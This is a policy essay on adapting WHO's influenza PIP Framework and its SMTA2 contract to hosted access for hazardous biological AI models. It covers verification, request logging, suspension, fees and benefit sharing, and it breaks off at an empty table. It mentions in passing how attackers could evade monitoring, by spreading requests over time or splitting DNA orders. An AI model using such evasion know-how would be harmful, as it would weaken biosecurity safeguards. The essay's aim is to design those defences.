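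Carter and Butchello are right about computing costs, but hosting helps only the people who pass the check, and those people still depend on the host, which can raise its prices or change its terms. Carter and Butchello also acknowledge a problem of trust. Scientists abroad may find it difficult to use a platform run by the American government, and some may fear that revealing their research interests could lose them funding.

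OpenAI's academic offer shows how unequal access can be. Laboratories at American universities can apply for a plan that includes free seats. A university laboratory in Kenya would have to apply through a business agreement at OpenAI's published prices, unless it qualified for a special programme. It would be at a disadvantage if it couldn't get into the Research tier, because GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 61.3 percent in OpenAI's tests on tasks contributed by working scientists, compared with 44 percent for version 5.5. The geographical limit on the academic plan doesn't distinguish safe users from dangerous ones, though there may be commercial or administrative reasons for it.

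CEPI plans to publish objective criteria in advance, and the Nairobi participants wanted local circumstances to be considered when deciding which institutions to trust. The two aims can conflict, because a fixed list of requirements is predictable but may exclude an unusual laboratory that a local reviewer would consider sound.

Bloomfield and colleagues pay less attention to poorer countries. They want public money to build a secure research platform that small laboratories could afford, with user fees covering part of its running costs. They hope other countries will adopt similar rules. A government that couldn't afford such a platform would have to send its scientists to another country's, possibly to study data from its own outbreaks.

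### The cost to open science

Scientists publish code and data so that others can check their results and build on them, and most journals and many funders require it. Managed access makes this checking and building harder. It also adds costs, and Carter and Butchello's interviewees mentioned hosting fees, lawyers and staff to check applicants. A university group may be able to set up managed access but struggle to maintain it after its grant ends or key people leave.

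Carter and Butchello reply that most models should fall into the lower risk levels, and that developers should treat peer review and attempts to reproduce a result as legitimate reasons for full access. They want funders to pay for shared platforms so that each laboratory doesn't have to build its own. If funders did, these proposals would address much of the cost. They would still exclude people who come across a model and try something its developers hadn't thought of, because those people have no project to describe when they apply.

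Bloomfield and colleagues would leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted. They promise deadlines and appeals, which respond to a real problem. Scientists who ask the US National Institutes of Health for human genetic data can wait months and have found some decisions arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that controlling a few hazardous datasets could make it safer to publish models openly. This is plausible if the model is harmless without those data and the data stay secure.

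### Whether anyone owes benefits in return

None of the four schemes, as published, requires users or developers to set aside a share of their products for others, as SMTA2 requires of vaccine makers. OpenAI's customers pay for access, but the money goes to OpenAI. OpenAI requires that the purpose of the research be to benefit the public, but a company could meet this requirement by developing a useful drug and then sell it at any price.

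The closest thing to a duty to share is in OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which offers free use of the model for defensive projects such as outbreak detection and medical countermeasures. Applicants must explain how they will make their results available, and they should intend to license or distribute their work "for maximal public benefit and sharing". OpenAI gives priority to those with a clear plan for doing so. It uses these conditions to choose projects, and they don't entitle any country to a particular product or quantity.

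The proposals by Carter and Butchello and by Bloomfield and colleagues cover who gets access and how safely they use it. Neither would require a developer to give anything back to the countries whose pathogen data helped to train a model. CEPI has a long-standing commitment to equitable access and will sign agreements with its main users, so it could still add such a requirement. In its published plan, CEPI promises fair access to the platform but does not mention a share of the vaccines that people develop with it.

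## What influenza supplies that biological AI lacks

Vaccine makers accept duties under the influenza Framework that no current AI scheme imposes on developers or users. They do so because they rely on the laboratory network every year for their seasonal vaccine, and its laboratories hold viruses that are hard to get elsewhere. There are few enough companies for WHO to find them all, and WHO can count what they owe in doses. Governments supply the viruses and can stop if they get nothing in return. The network had also been running for decades before governments attached contracts to it.

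Biological AI meets these conditions only in part. Nobody appears to have proposed applying the Framework to AI models, so this comparison is original reasoning. The nearest published work is more general. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) want to combine redistribution of AI's economic gains with technology transfer and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for governing the most advanced AI, mentions the Nagoya Protocol in a footnote as a deal that gives the Global South benefits in exchange for genetic resources.

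The Brussels Times' *Open access or open extraction* credits the Framework with securing virus samples but says it failed to deliver benefits reliably, partly because the link between using a virus and owing something in return was too weak. This criticism is harsh on the vaccine commitments, which no pandemic has yet triggered, but fair about companies that can work from a genetic sequence alone. The link between using an AI model and owing something in return would be even weaker.

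### A reason to keep coming back

Seasonal vaccine sales tie companies to the network. According to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, world demand for seasonal vaccine was about 760 million doses in 2022, while pandemic vaccine has effectively no commercial market. The paper also reports that companies' annual payments to WHO are based on their seasonal sales.

Companies also need fresh viruses because influenza keeps changing, whereas a downloaded AI model doesn't go out of date in the same way. A scientist who uses one to design enzymes can keep the same weights for years, and they will work as well as they did at first even if a better version comes out.

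Some biological AI models do need regular updates. One that predicts which variants of a circulating virus will escape immunity needs data on recent variants, much as a vaccine maker needs recent strains. But anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on new sequences, many of which are public, without going back to the developer.

### Finding the companies

According to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, about 30 companies make influenza vaccine in bulk and another 12 only fill and package it. They need a regulator's approval to sell it, so a new manufacturer can't stay hidden for long.

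Developers of biological AI are more varied. Carter and Butchello list eight categories of tool that someone could misuse, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments. Their case studies of managed access include a small foundation that shares datasets, and US national laboratories with their own lawyers and computing centres. University groups also build these tools. Many have no money for checking users and no product to sell, so negotiating a contract for a percentage of their sales would not be worth the effort.

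The group would be smaller if a scheme covered only the most hazardous models. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at their two higher risk levels than at the lower ones. Keeping the list current would still be difficult, because developers generally don't need a licence to publish a model, and other people can make a fairly harmless model more hazardous. For example, the researchers who trained Evo 2 on human viruses were not the ones who built it.

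### What a laboratory can refuse to send

WHO's contract depends on the network's ability to withhold a virus until a company agrees to terms. Delays in getting viruses cause problems for companies. The National Academies cite an industry report of six-to-nine-month waits for influenza samples, and add that the Nagoya Protocol has forced vaccine makers to use alternative strains. The industry has an interest in complaining about access laws, but vaccine makers would not need alternative strains if they could easily get the preferred ones elsewhere.

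A virus isn't perfectly controllable either, since a recipient can grow more of it from one vial. But each new holder needs a suitable laboratory and somebody willing to transport the material. Copying model weights requires neither, and the copy works as well as the original.

Withholding a model's weights may not be enough to make companies accept the developer's terms. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described biological AI tools as a condensed form of the data used to train them, so a company that dislikes the terms may be able to train an equivalent model from public data. Regulators' tests give vaccine makers a reason to want a real virus even when they have its sequence, but no regulator requires a drug company to use a particular developer's AI model.

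### Counting what a company owes

WHO's share of pandemic vaccine is a simple percentage of a factory's output, but a model has no obvious equivalent. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three things that countries or companies could share: the resources for building AI, access to the systems, and money.

Access to a hosted model is probably the easiest of these to measure. If a provider had a million hours of computing time a year and reserved 10 percent for approved laboratories in poorer countries, an auditor could check the provider's records to see whether those laboratories got their 100,000 hours. Sharing a model would also cause less conflict than sharing vaccine, because a laboratory in Nairobi can use a model without taking it away from one in Boston, as long as there is enough computing power.

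A vaccine dose protects someone once a nurse gives it, whereas an hour of computing produces at best a promising design. A country without the laboratories to test that design, or a factory to make the product, may get little from its share of computing time.

Model developers can't offer doses because they don't make any. A company that uses a model to design a vaccine could offer them, but it would probably have used dozens of other tools and datasets too, and somebody would have to decide how much each one contributed. Basecamp Research, a biological AI company, says it can do something similar for data. According to Fortune's *Basecamp Research gathered genomic data from 100 million species* (2026), it tags the origin of each sample, measures how much the sample contributes to a model's outputs and pays royalties accordingly. Basecamp controls its own collection, which makes this much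 easier. Knowledge Ecology International (2026) warns that it is hard to track who has held each piece of data while rapidly combining data from many sources, as people often do to train models.

The draft rule in Knowledge Ecology International's *IGWG 7* attaches the duty to sales, which would avoid the tracing problem. It would apply only to products for the pathogen in question, and WHO would have the same claim to a vaccine designed with AI as to any other. This looks more workable than measuring a model's contribution, but WHO's leverage would come from governments' control over vaccine sales, not from access to the AI model.

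### A different supplier

Indonesia had viruses that other countries wanted, so it could put pressure on WHO. The National Academies call sovereignty one of the few levers that countries in the Global South have for getting fairer access to vaccines. These countries would have much less to withhold in a negotiation over AI models.

Companies in a few countries develop the most capable models. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted mainly the United States and China as frontier AI states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to join them. That count covers general-purpose AI, and specialised biological models may come from more places. Still, companies build advanced models in few of the countries where new viruses tend to emerge.

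Indonesia demanded a share of vaccine because it feared it would get none. A developer that supplies a biological AI model can charge for it, and has no reason of its own to ask users to donate vaccine to third countries. Under the Framework, the same governments could supply virus samples and ask for something in return, but the governments that want vaccine donations from a model's users don't hold the model.

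The positions on openness are also partly reversed for biological AI. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2026) describes rich countries as defending open access to pathogen sequences and preferring flexible, voluntary commitments from manufacturers. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* argues that the United States must preserve its lead in AI and biotechnology. A government could consistently hold both views, but a country that published its sequences freely might then have to pay to use a model trained on them, and would have some reason to feel as Indonesia did about vaccines. However, some capable models are open, and scientists in poorer countries also benefit from other countries' open data.

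Poorer countries still have some leverage because they can set terms for new data, though they can't withdraw sequences that developers have already copied. Basecamp says it has paid royalties to 60 organisations in 21 countries since 2023. This is the company's own figure and doesn't show how much each organisation received, but it suggests that developers will pay when they need continuing access to places and samples they can't get otherwise. In this respect, Basecamp's arrangement is closer to the Framework than any of the schemes for controlling hazardous models.

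Countries could also refuse to join an international agreement on AI. Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* predicts that many states outside the AI frontier will join only if they receive a share of the benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Maas and Villalobos to offer market access and benefit-sharing as incentives to join. Refusing would give a country leverage only if the leading states needed its cooperation, for example because it could host a dangerous model that they had banned at home. But Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use the promise of AI benefits to push weaker ones into policies against their interests.

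AI also has no counterpart to the influenza laboratory network. WHO added contracts to a service whose members already knew each other and followed common procedures. The National Academies called this an influenza "ecosystem" and didn't consider it realistic to extend the Framework even to other respiratory viruses. In AI, hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can require users to register and accept a licence, and commercial services run biological models for customers. Carter and Butchello suggest that a platform could build on an existing community, such as researchers with the same funder, whose members are easier to verify. But these platforms compete with one another, and standard licences for biological AI tools don't yet exist.

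### Who may receive it at all

The largest difference is purpose. The Framework's members wanted more viruses to reach laboratories and more vaccine to reach patients, so when a company asks for a virus, WHO's main concern is what the company will give in return. With a hazardous model, somebody first has to decide whether the applicant should have it at all. A promise of benefits doesn't help with that decision, because someone planning an attack would readily promise to donate vaccine.

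The consequences of a mistake differ too. A manufacturer that fails to deliver its doses in March can still deliver them in June. People may die during the delay, but the later doses will protect others. If someone leaks a model's weights, the developer can punish the person responsible but cannot recover the copies.

Adding recipients increases the risk for model weights in a way it doesn't for vaccine commitments. Suppose 100 manufacturers of equal size each have a 1 percent chance of breaking their promise to supply vaccine. WHO would expect to lose about 1 percent of the promised supply. If 100 organisations hold a model's weights, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A single leak is enough to defeat the access controls. These percentages are invented, but the pattern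 doesn't depend on them. WHO can tolerate a few broken promises, but a developer that shares weights needs every recipient to keep them secure.

Some ways of sharing benefits would therefore make a hazardous model more dangerous. For example, SMTA2 includes the option of licensing technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Licensing a model's weights this way would add more holders, each of which could leak them. Dennis and colleagues list the spread of dangerous capabilities among the main risks of sharing AI's benefits. Adan and colleagues include non-proliferation in their framework for the same reason, so it already differs somewhat from the influenza framework.

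Thousands of scientists could use a model without each having a copy of its weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes two ways to give countries access to an advanced model. Users could reach it directly through the developer's service, or the developer could transfer it securely to one licensed organisation in each participating country to run for local users. The second option would give countries more independence, but the weights could leak from more places.

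### Whether hosted access restores leverage

Hosting is also the best reply to the claim that AI lacks a recurring need. A company that receives a virus takes it to its own laboratory, but one that uses a hosted model has to return to the provider for every result, and the provider can cut it off at any time. In that respect, the provider has more control over its customers than WHO has over vaccine makers.

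Hosted access also creates a record of what customers asked for and, if the host verifies them, who they are. An anonymous sequence database has no such record. *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), from the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, argues that nobody can monitor compliance without one. The host could also require a vaccine company to promise a share of its production before giving it an account.

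New versions would strengthen a provider's hold on the companies that use its model. GPT-Rosalind-6 did much better than version 5.5 on working scientists' tasks, so a company that lost access to it would probably notice. A provider that keeps improving its model has something new to offer at each contract renewal, as the influenza network does each season.

How long that advantage lasts depends on how soon customers can get a comparable model elsewhere. Openly available general-purpose models have tended to approach the best closed ones within months. If a provider released a better model once a year and an open model matched it six months later, a customer could leave during the second half of each year and lose little. If the provider released a new version every six months, it would always be ahead, but perhaps not by enough to make a company give up a tenth of its vaccine.

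Comparisons of this kind are based on general-purpose models and may not hold for specialised biological ones. The lag could be shorter, and there was almost no lag for Evo 2 because its developers made the weights available. It could be much longer for a model trained on private experimental results that nobody else can reproduce. However, the comparisons are directly relevant to GPT-Rosalind-6, because it has the same weights as OpenAI's main model.

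Competition between AI hosts may matter more than open models. Vaccine companies all deal with one influenza network, with no rival offering easier terms. If one AI host demanded a share of its customers' vaccine, they could move to another that charged only a fee, so a benefit-sharing duty would probably need a law that covered every major host. The Belfer Center notes that safeguards on advanced AI in the United States are still mostly voluntary, and a duty to share benefits abroad would be harder to pass than a safety rule.

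Hosting a model would give its provider the most leverage in a pandemic, when a vaccine company couldn't wait six months for an open alternative. But a provider that held back a useful model over contract terms while people were dying would face the same criticism Indonesia did. It would do better to agree on terms before a pandemic, as WHO has tried to do with manufacturers.

Better versions can also achieve only so much for security. A vaccine company wants the newest model because its competitors will have it, but someone who wants to cause harm needs only a model that is good enough, and an old copy doesn't become safer when the developer releases a new one. Hosted access therefore gives a provider some power over legitimate customers, whom it could ask for benefits, and over anyone who can't get an adequate model elsewhere, but none over someone who already has the weights of one.

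### What may stay scarce

Data could remain harder to copy than models. Carter and Butchello call data a key bottleneck for biological AI, especially for work on pathogens. According to Euronews (2026), Bloomfield and colleagues argue that limiting access to sensitive data is more important now that developers around the world release open-weight biological models.

Such data would resemble influenza viruses in that laboratories would keep producing new results as viruses changed, developers would need those results to keep their models current, and a custodian could refuse access. Under their proposal, the custodian would also keep the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. Countries that supplied samples from their outbreaks could, in principle, ask for a share of the benefits as a condition of supplying more.

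This is the most plausible way to recreate the Framework's leverage, but it has two weaknesses. If models can learn enough from public sequences, developers won't need the restricted data. A custodian set up to prevent misuse would also have to judge applicants by the danger they posed, but if it had to secure vaccine for poorer countries as well, it might come under pressure to approve a risky applicant that offered a generous share.

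Computing power is another candidate. Advanced chips are physical objects that a supplier can count and refuse to ship, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* includes a plan for a US-led partnership to distribute them to participating states. But further training an open model usually takes far less computing power than building one from scratch, so a chip shortage would do little to stop someone from adapting a model like Evo 2. Controlling chips would also give leverage to the states that already lead in AI, and none to the countries where viruses emerge.

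Synthetic DNA may be the closest physical counterpart to a vial of virus. A design for a dangerous virus stays on a computer until someone makes its genetic material, which usually means ordering it from a company. That company can check every customer and every order, and customers must return for each new sequence. The Belfer Center recommends mandatory screening in the United States for all orders longer than 50 of DNA's chemical letters, because current rules don't bind every private supplier. It warns that customers can split a suspicious sequence across several orders. Screening would help prevent misuse even after a model's weights leaked, but it wouldn't give poorer countries any claim to the vaccines that other customers designed.

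## Which parts could be written into agreements for biological AI models

Suppose an international non-profit organisation runs a biological AI model that predicts how mutations would change a virus's ability to infect people and escape immunity. A vaccine designer could use the predictions to decide which variants a vaccine should cover, and a malicious user could use them to choose mutations. Carter and Butchello's example of the highest risk level is a similar model, trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new experiments. The organisation (the host) keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send requests over the internet and get back results.

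An organisation hosting biological AI models might have users including a university in Ghana, a public health institute in Vietnam and a vaccine company with annual revenue of US$6 billion. No such host exists yet, although CEPI's planned platform would come close. The host would need a standard agreement, and could adapt much of it from SMTA2, WHO's contract with outside recipients of influenza viruses.

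### A direct contract with each user

> The host and the user are the only parties to this agreement. The host opens an account only after the user has signed.

SMTA2 has the same two-party form, so WHO could sign up companies without waiting for governments to ratify a treaty. The host could do the same in any country whose laws allow it. It could also enforce the rule about signing before access more easily than WHO does, because it only has to keep an account switched off until the user signs.

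WHO negotiates the legal terms of each SMTA2 with the recipient. A model host with hundreds of users couldn't do this, and a small university couldn't afford the lawyers. The host should publish complete terms and make any change apply to all users at once.

The host may need more flexibility with the people who supply its training data. The small foundation in Carter and Butchello's case studies found that a single licence often didn't meet its data suppliers' needs, and it spent considerable time and legal fees on the problem. The host could copy the standing consent that countries give when they send viruses to the influenza network. A data supplier would agree once that any approved user may use the model, provided the host never releases the data or the weights.

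WHO's model contract preserves WHO's immunity from national laws and courts. An ordinary non-profit organisation has no such immunity, so the host would have to obey the government of the country where it keeps its computers. That government could demand the host's records or forbid it to serve users in Vietnam, and no contract with the Vietnamese institute could prevent this. The host could at least promise to tell users about such an order where the law allows it.

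The host could copy SMTA2's emergency exception by giving a public health institute a 30-day account during an outbreak while the institute's lawyers read the contract. The host should still check the identity of everyone who uses the account.

### What the agreement covers

> This agreement covers the model, any version adapted with the user's data, and any set of results large enough to help train a similar model.

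A hosted model's outputs could create a gap like the one genetic sequences created in the Framework. Without access to the weights, a user could still send millions of requests and train another model on the answers. The copy might be imperfect, but the host would have no control over it.

The host would therefore have to limit how many results users can keep and publish without restriction. It might, for example, allow up to 10,000 per project and treat any larger set as covered material. The 10,000 figure is made up for illustration, and the right limit would depend on tests of how many results it takes to train a useful copy of the model.

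The 2011 PIP Framework lets laboratories share materials for non-commercial public health work, such as surveillance and quality checks, without treating them as PIP biological materials. This exemption suits viruses that governments want shared quickly. In the AI agreement, a public health purpose could excuse the Vietnamese institute from paying, but not from identity checks or logging, because anyone who stole its account login would get the same answers as its staff.

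### Different duties for different users

> Every user accepts the same safety duties. Companies also pay a yearly contribution and provide a benefit from a published list. The host does not charge universities or public health institutes, but asks them to consider contributing.

WHO's lighter terms for universities make sense for benefit sharing, but relaxing the safety rules in the same way would be a mistake, because a university may have more visitors, faster staff turnover and a less secure network than a drug company.

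The host should therefore decide what a user owes separately from what the user may do with the model. The Ghanaian university might only want to rank variants that scientists have already found in patients. The vaccine company might want predictions about variants that don't exist yet. It should face a stricter review even though it is richer and better known, and its payment should never count in favour of its application.

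SMTA2 puts biotechnology firms in the same category as universities, but the host should separate them. Even then, a small firm would owe little if payments depended on revenue. If a larger company bought the firm, the buyer would take over its duties.

WHO's network supplies candidate vaccine viruses to manufacturers "on a no preference basis". The host could adopt this rule for companies with the same level of access, so that none could pay to be served first. It would also need a rule for busy periods because, unlike laboratories, which can grow more virus when demand rises, it can't quickly add computers. In an outbreak, public health institutes in affected countries could go first.

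### The ban on passing things on

> Only named people may use the account. The user may not give access, adapted versions or large sets of results to anyone who hasn't signed. A company must sign if another user sends requests on its behalf.

The host should adopt SMTA2's ban on passing material to non-signatories, but not the freedom it gives signatories to exchange material with one another. The Ghanaian university may have approval to study Lassa virus and the company to study influenza, so signing shouldn't entitle either to see the other's results. They could share large sets of results within a project the host had approved for both.

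The rule on indirect use follows the WHO amendment of 2019. The host would need this rule from the start because universities don't pay, so a company could otherwise avoid both the bill and the review by funding a university laboratory to send its requests.

Agreements need a more careful rule on publication than SMTA2's duty to acknowledge the supplying laboratories. Users should be free to publish ordinary results. If a result could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, the user should discuss it with the host before publishing it. The host could give journal reviewers temporary accounts so they can check a paper without receiving the model.

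### From a register of shipments to a log of use

> The host records who sent each request, when, for which project, and what the model returned. It keeps individual requests confidential and publishes a yearly summary.

The host's computers would log every request automatically, so its records should be more complete than WHO's register.

The log can't be public in the way WHO's register is. Competitors could use it to learn which vaccines a company was planning, and an attacker could search it for dangerous answers. The yearly summary could name the institutions with accounts and give the number of projects on each pathogen. The detailed log would be worth stealing, so the host should encrypt it, restrict which staff can read it and delete entries after a fixed period, perhaps five years.

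During a pandemic emergency, WHO's Director-General may temporarily relax the duty to record transfers of the pandemic strain, so that the register doesn't slow laboratories down. Automatic logging takes no staff time, so the model's host would have no reason to stop it. Delays would come from staff checking unusual requests. For a public health institute it already knew well, the host could release results first and check afterwards. This carries some risk, and the host should allow it only for work on the pandemic virus, the same limit that applies when WHO relaxes its recording duty.

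Network laboratories must also send a summary of their findings to the country that supplied a virus. Similarly, a model's host could send each data supplier a yearly list of the projects that used the model to study viruses the supplier had provided data about. But the host couldn't honestly tell Ghana, for example, how much Ghanaian sequences had contributed to a particular answer from the model.

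Like WHO's register, the log would record nothing that happened inside the user's laboratory. The host would know that the company had asked about 500 versions of a protein, but not whether anyone had made them.

### Safety terms the Framework lacks

> The user proves the identity of each person who will use the model and describes each project. The host reviews both before giving access. It monitors requests and may suspend an account immediately if it suspects misuse. Each side protects its systems and reports any security failure within 24 hours.

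To verify identity, the host could use the checks that Carter and Butchello recommend for high-risk models. They also suggest a training module on preventing misuse, if one is available. A few of their interviewees thought that basic checks on users of hosted models would reduce the chance of general-purpose AI systems and other bots gaining access. The vaccine company may well want its own AI agent to send requests. A named employee should then be responsible for everything the agent does.

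Projects need review after they start as well as before. Suppose the Vietnamese institute gets approval to check whether existing vaccine strains match H5N1 viruses from recent patients. A month later, someone using its account asks which mutations would let the virus escape every existing vaccine. The request might come from a vaccine designer with a good reason to ask, or from an attacker. Screening software could detect that it falls outside the approved project, but couldn't determine who sent it or why.

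The host would hold back the answer and phone the scientist in charge. If she explained the request and extended the project, the institute might lose a day. If she knew nothing about it, the host would probably have found a stolen account. This check works when behaviour changes suddenly, but a patient attacker could spread requests over months so that none stood out. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped.

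The agreement should also require users to declare any link between the model and an automated laboratory. With such a link, software could design a molecule, have a robot make and test it, and use the result in the next request with little human involvement. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), endorsed by organisations from countries including the United States, China, Russia and India, calls for safety tests to cover linked models, robots and other tools as well as single models.

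WHO reviews an alleged breach before it suspends a network laboratory. The host of a biological AI model should suspend a user's access first, because an attacker could collect a lot of results during a review. The host would then have to give the user written reasons within, say, five working days, and allow an appeal to someone who hadn't made the decision.

A mistaken suspension could do harm in an outbreak, so the host's own staff could run urgent requests for the Vietnamese institute until the review was over. The two sides could use binding arbitration, as under SMTA2, for disputes about money, but the account should stay suspended while an arbitrator considers a suspected misuse.

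The model SMTA2 doesn't set out the provider's obligations. In the AI agreement, the provider's obligations would be among the most important terms, because only the host holds the weights. The host should promise to let outsiders test its security, to require two people to approve any copying of the weights, and to tell users promptly about a breach. Liability would add little protection, because if a stolen model helped someone start an epidemic, the damage would far exceed what a non-profit organisation could pay.

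### Who advises the host, and when the terms change

Eighteen outside experts review the host's decisions and publish a yearly report. The host reviews the technical limits every six months and the whole agreement every year.

WHO's *PIP Framework Advisory Group* describes the group as a mix of policymakers, public health experts and influenza specialists. Members can serve up to two three-year terms, and a third of the seats come up for renewal each year. Manufacturers have no seats, though the group may consult them. The host could keep this structure and replace most of the influenza specialists with experts in biosecurity, AI and computer security.

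WHO's Director-General appoints the members in consultation with governments. The host has no member states, and shouldn't choose all its own reviewers. The governments that fund it could nominate some members, and regional science academies could nominate the rest. The endorsements of INHR's proposals suggest that experts from rival countries can agree on principles, but nobody has asked them to decide together whether a particular laboratory should get an account.

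A group of 18 that meets occasionally couldn't approve every project, so the host's staff would do that and the group would check their work. If the host received 400 applications a year, the group could read a random 40 and every appeal. It could also compare refusal rates by region. If the host refused 30 percent of African applicants and 10 percent of European ones, the group would have a reason to read those files, though the difference alone wouldn't prove bias.

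WHO's group meets in private, and its members can't speak publicly about its work without authorisation. The host should keep hazardous details private too, but it shouldn't be able to stop the group from publishing its report.

These agreements would have to be reviewed much more often than the Framework, which governments planned to review five years after adopting it, or manufacturers' contracts, which WHO reviews every four years. AI models can change faster than that, and GPT-Rosalind improved greatly within its first year. The host could put its technical limits in an annex and review them every six months and before releasing any new version. It would need the right to tighten these limits immediately, but changes to payments could wait for the yearly review.

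Scheduled reviews don't guarantee decisions. WHO has to report to governments every two years on how the definition of covered materials is working, and governments still haven't settled what to do about genetic sequences. The host could make permission to use the model's most hazardous functions expire unless the reviewers renewed it. If the reviewers deadlocked, users would then lose access to those functions instead of keeping it under outdated limits. Honest users would lose access too, so the host should reserve expiry for the few functions that worry it most. Reviewers should also be able to relax a rule, for example if a comparable model became freely available and restrictions on this one mainly inconvenienced scientists.

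### Splitting US$10 million among companies

Suppose the host costs US$20 million a year, and ten companies with a combined revenue of US$100 billion use the model. Under the influenza formula, the companies would pay half the cost, with each owing US$100,000 for every US$1 billion of its revenue. Governments and charities would have to cover the other US$10 million.

| Users | Revenue of each | Payment by each | Total |
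|---|---|---|---|
| 2 large drug companies | US$40 billion | US$4 million | US$8 million |
| 3 medium-sized companies | US$6 billion | US$600,000 | US$1.8 million |
| 5 small biotechnology firms | US$400 million | US$40,000 | US$200,000 |
| Universities and public health institutes | Exempt | Nothing | Nothing |

The host would have less trouble than WHO in finding the companies that should pay, because it would already have a list of its customers. WHO initially identified almost 200 companies and kept slightly fewer than 40, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Fine Tuning Pandemic Flu Preparedness Strategy, Use Of Industry Contributions* (2013). It based their payments on sales, and most of them accepted the amounts. In its *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution Questionnaire 2026* (2026), WHO still asks companies to complete every question, even if they have answered before.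 The host would only need its customers' audited accounts.

Total revenue is a crude basis for the split. A large drug company might earn most of its money from cancer medicines and use the model for one small project, yet owe US$4 million. In 2012, Intellectual Property Watch reported that the influenza industry had proposed a narrower basis, which combined sales of seasonal and pre-pandemic vaccine with sales from the previous pandemic. The host could similarly count only revenue from vaccines and infectious-disease medicines.

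If one of the two large companies left, the others would have to pay about US$167,000 for every US$1 billion of revenue to raise the same total. The vaccine company's bill would rise from US$600,000 to US$1 million. A cap might keep the large companies from leaving, but the other eight would have to pay more. With a cap of US$2.5 million per company, the two large ones would pay US$5 million between them and the other eight would pay the remaining US$5 million. The vaccine company's share would be US$1.5 million.

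Relying on two customers could also affect safety decisions. The host could lose US$4 million, a fifth of its budget, if it closed a large company's account. WHO's collaborating centres must pay for their core influenza work with money from governments or other non-commercial sources. The host could likewise use its public funding for security and for the staff who decide on access and suspensions, and use companies' payments for computing and support.

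Late payment would be a bigger problem for the host than for WHO. *WHO Influenza Preparedness Report Shows Companies Not Fulfilling Obligations* (Saez, 2014) reports that after two years of regular invoices, WHO's Advisory Group warned that some companies weren't meeting their obligations and that this threatened the Framework's funding. Companies eventually paid nearly everything, but only 52 percent of the 2022 total arrived within the year.

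If the host's customers paid at the same rate, it would have US$5.2 million from them by the end of December. With the US$10 million in public money, that makes US$15.2 million, US$4.8 million less than it needs. If it spent evenly through the year, it would run out in early October, even if all that money had arrived by then. WHO can postpone a training course when payments are late, but the host has to keep paying for electricity and for the people who guard the weights.

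If companies eventually paid 98 percent, the host would permanently lose only US$200,000, so it would mainly need cash to cover late payments. A reserve of US$5 million would be enough. A 10 percent surcharge on companies' payments would raise US$1 million a year, so the host would need five years to build the reserve, unless its funders supplied it at the start.

The host could also require payment before renewing an account. WHO has no equivalent point at which to collect, because a company can owe the annual payment in a year when it doesn't request a virus. But the host shouldn't cut off a vaccine developer over an unpaid bill during an outbreak. It could allow 90 days' credit and resolve the unpaid bill afterwards.

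The total that companies owe should also change with the host's costs, unlike WHO's total, which has stayed at US$28 million. The host could write the calculation into its agreement. If the host's audited costs rose to US$26 million, companies would owe US$13 million the next year, or US$130,000 for every US$1 billion of revenue.

### What could replace vaccine doses

The yearly payment would keep the model running, but countries would benefit only if their scientists could use the model or if they received what others made with it. The host could reserve computing time for institutions in poorer countries. This fits the aim Cherian and Hebbeler set out for CEPI in *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness*, that scientists in Korea, Rwanda or the United States should all be able to use the AI tools CEPI supports.

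Hours of computing are easy to count, but they can go unused. If the host reserved 10 percent of its capacity but nobody at the Ghanaian university could prepare the data, the host could keep its promise at little expense without helping the university much. So the host should also report how many projects those institutions completed and how long they waited for results. Reserved time would add users, each of whom could misuse the model or lose a password, but it wouldn't create new copies of the weights. The new users would have to pass the same checks as everyone else.

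Training would help them use that time. Universities also offer it more often than any other benefit under SMTA2, so the host could reasonably expect it from them. Attendance is easy to measure but shows little about what people learned. A better measure would be how many of the trainees' institutions complete a project within two years. A course on interpreting predictions or securing a laboratory should be fairly safe, but one on designing viruses that escape immunity could teach the skills that the host wants to control.

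Companies and the host could also share safety tests. INHR recommends developing and sharing standard ways to evaluate models. It warns against checking a dangerous prediction in a laboratory if that could create a hazard, and suggests safer substitute experiments. The host could count the tests it shares, but it would learn more by checking whether another laboratory can reproduce the results.

Safety tests can be hazardous, because a record of how someone got past a safeguard is useful to an attacker. Carter and Butchello describe a study in *Science* that tested whether AI-designed sequences could get past DNA companies' screening. The researchers decided that some of their data and tools could help people evade that screening. Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation, IBBIS, then announced a tiered scheme for access to them. The host could similarly publish its methods and overall scores,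 and give the dangerous details only to vetted developers. This would make everyone somewhat safer, but it wouldn't provide treatment for patients in Ghana.

Requiring companies to share the resulting medicines would come closest to the influenza arrangement. The host could base this duty on whether a company had used the model, to avoid arguments about how much the model contributed. A company that had used it for an approved coronavirus project in the past ten years would owe a fixed share of any coronavirus vaccine it made in a pandemic. If the share were 2 percent, a company that made 100 million doses would owe 2 million to countries chosen according to public health risk and need. The host could use its log of model use to show that the duty applied and could count the doses, and sharing them would not spread the hazard.

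Getting companies to agree would be difficult. The host has much less leverage than WHO, and a company that disliked the 2 percent duty could choose another model. If it went to a provider with weaker checks, the duty would have made misuse harder to detect without securing any vaccine.

The host would do better to guarantee computing time and require companies either to help with training or safety tests or to provide the medicine share instead. A company that already planned to donate vaccine could prefer the medicine share, but doses it had promised WHO for influenza shouldn't count twice. The benefits an applicant offers should not improve its chances of getting access.

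### Which features carry over

| Feature of the Framework | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
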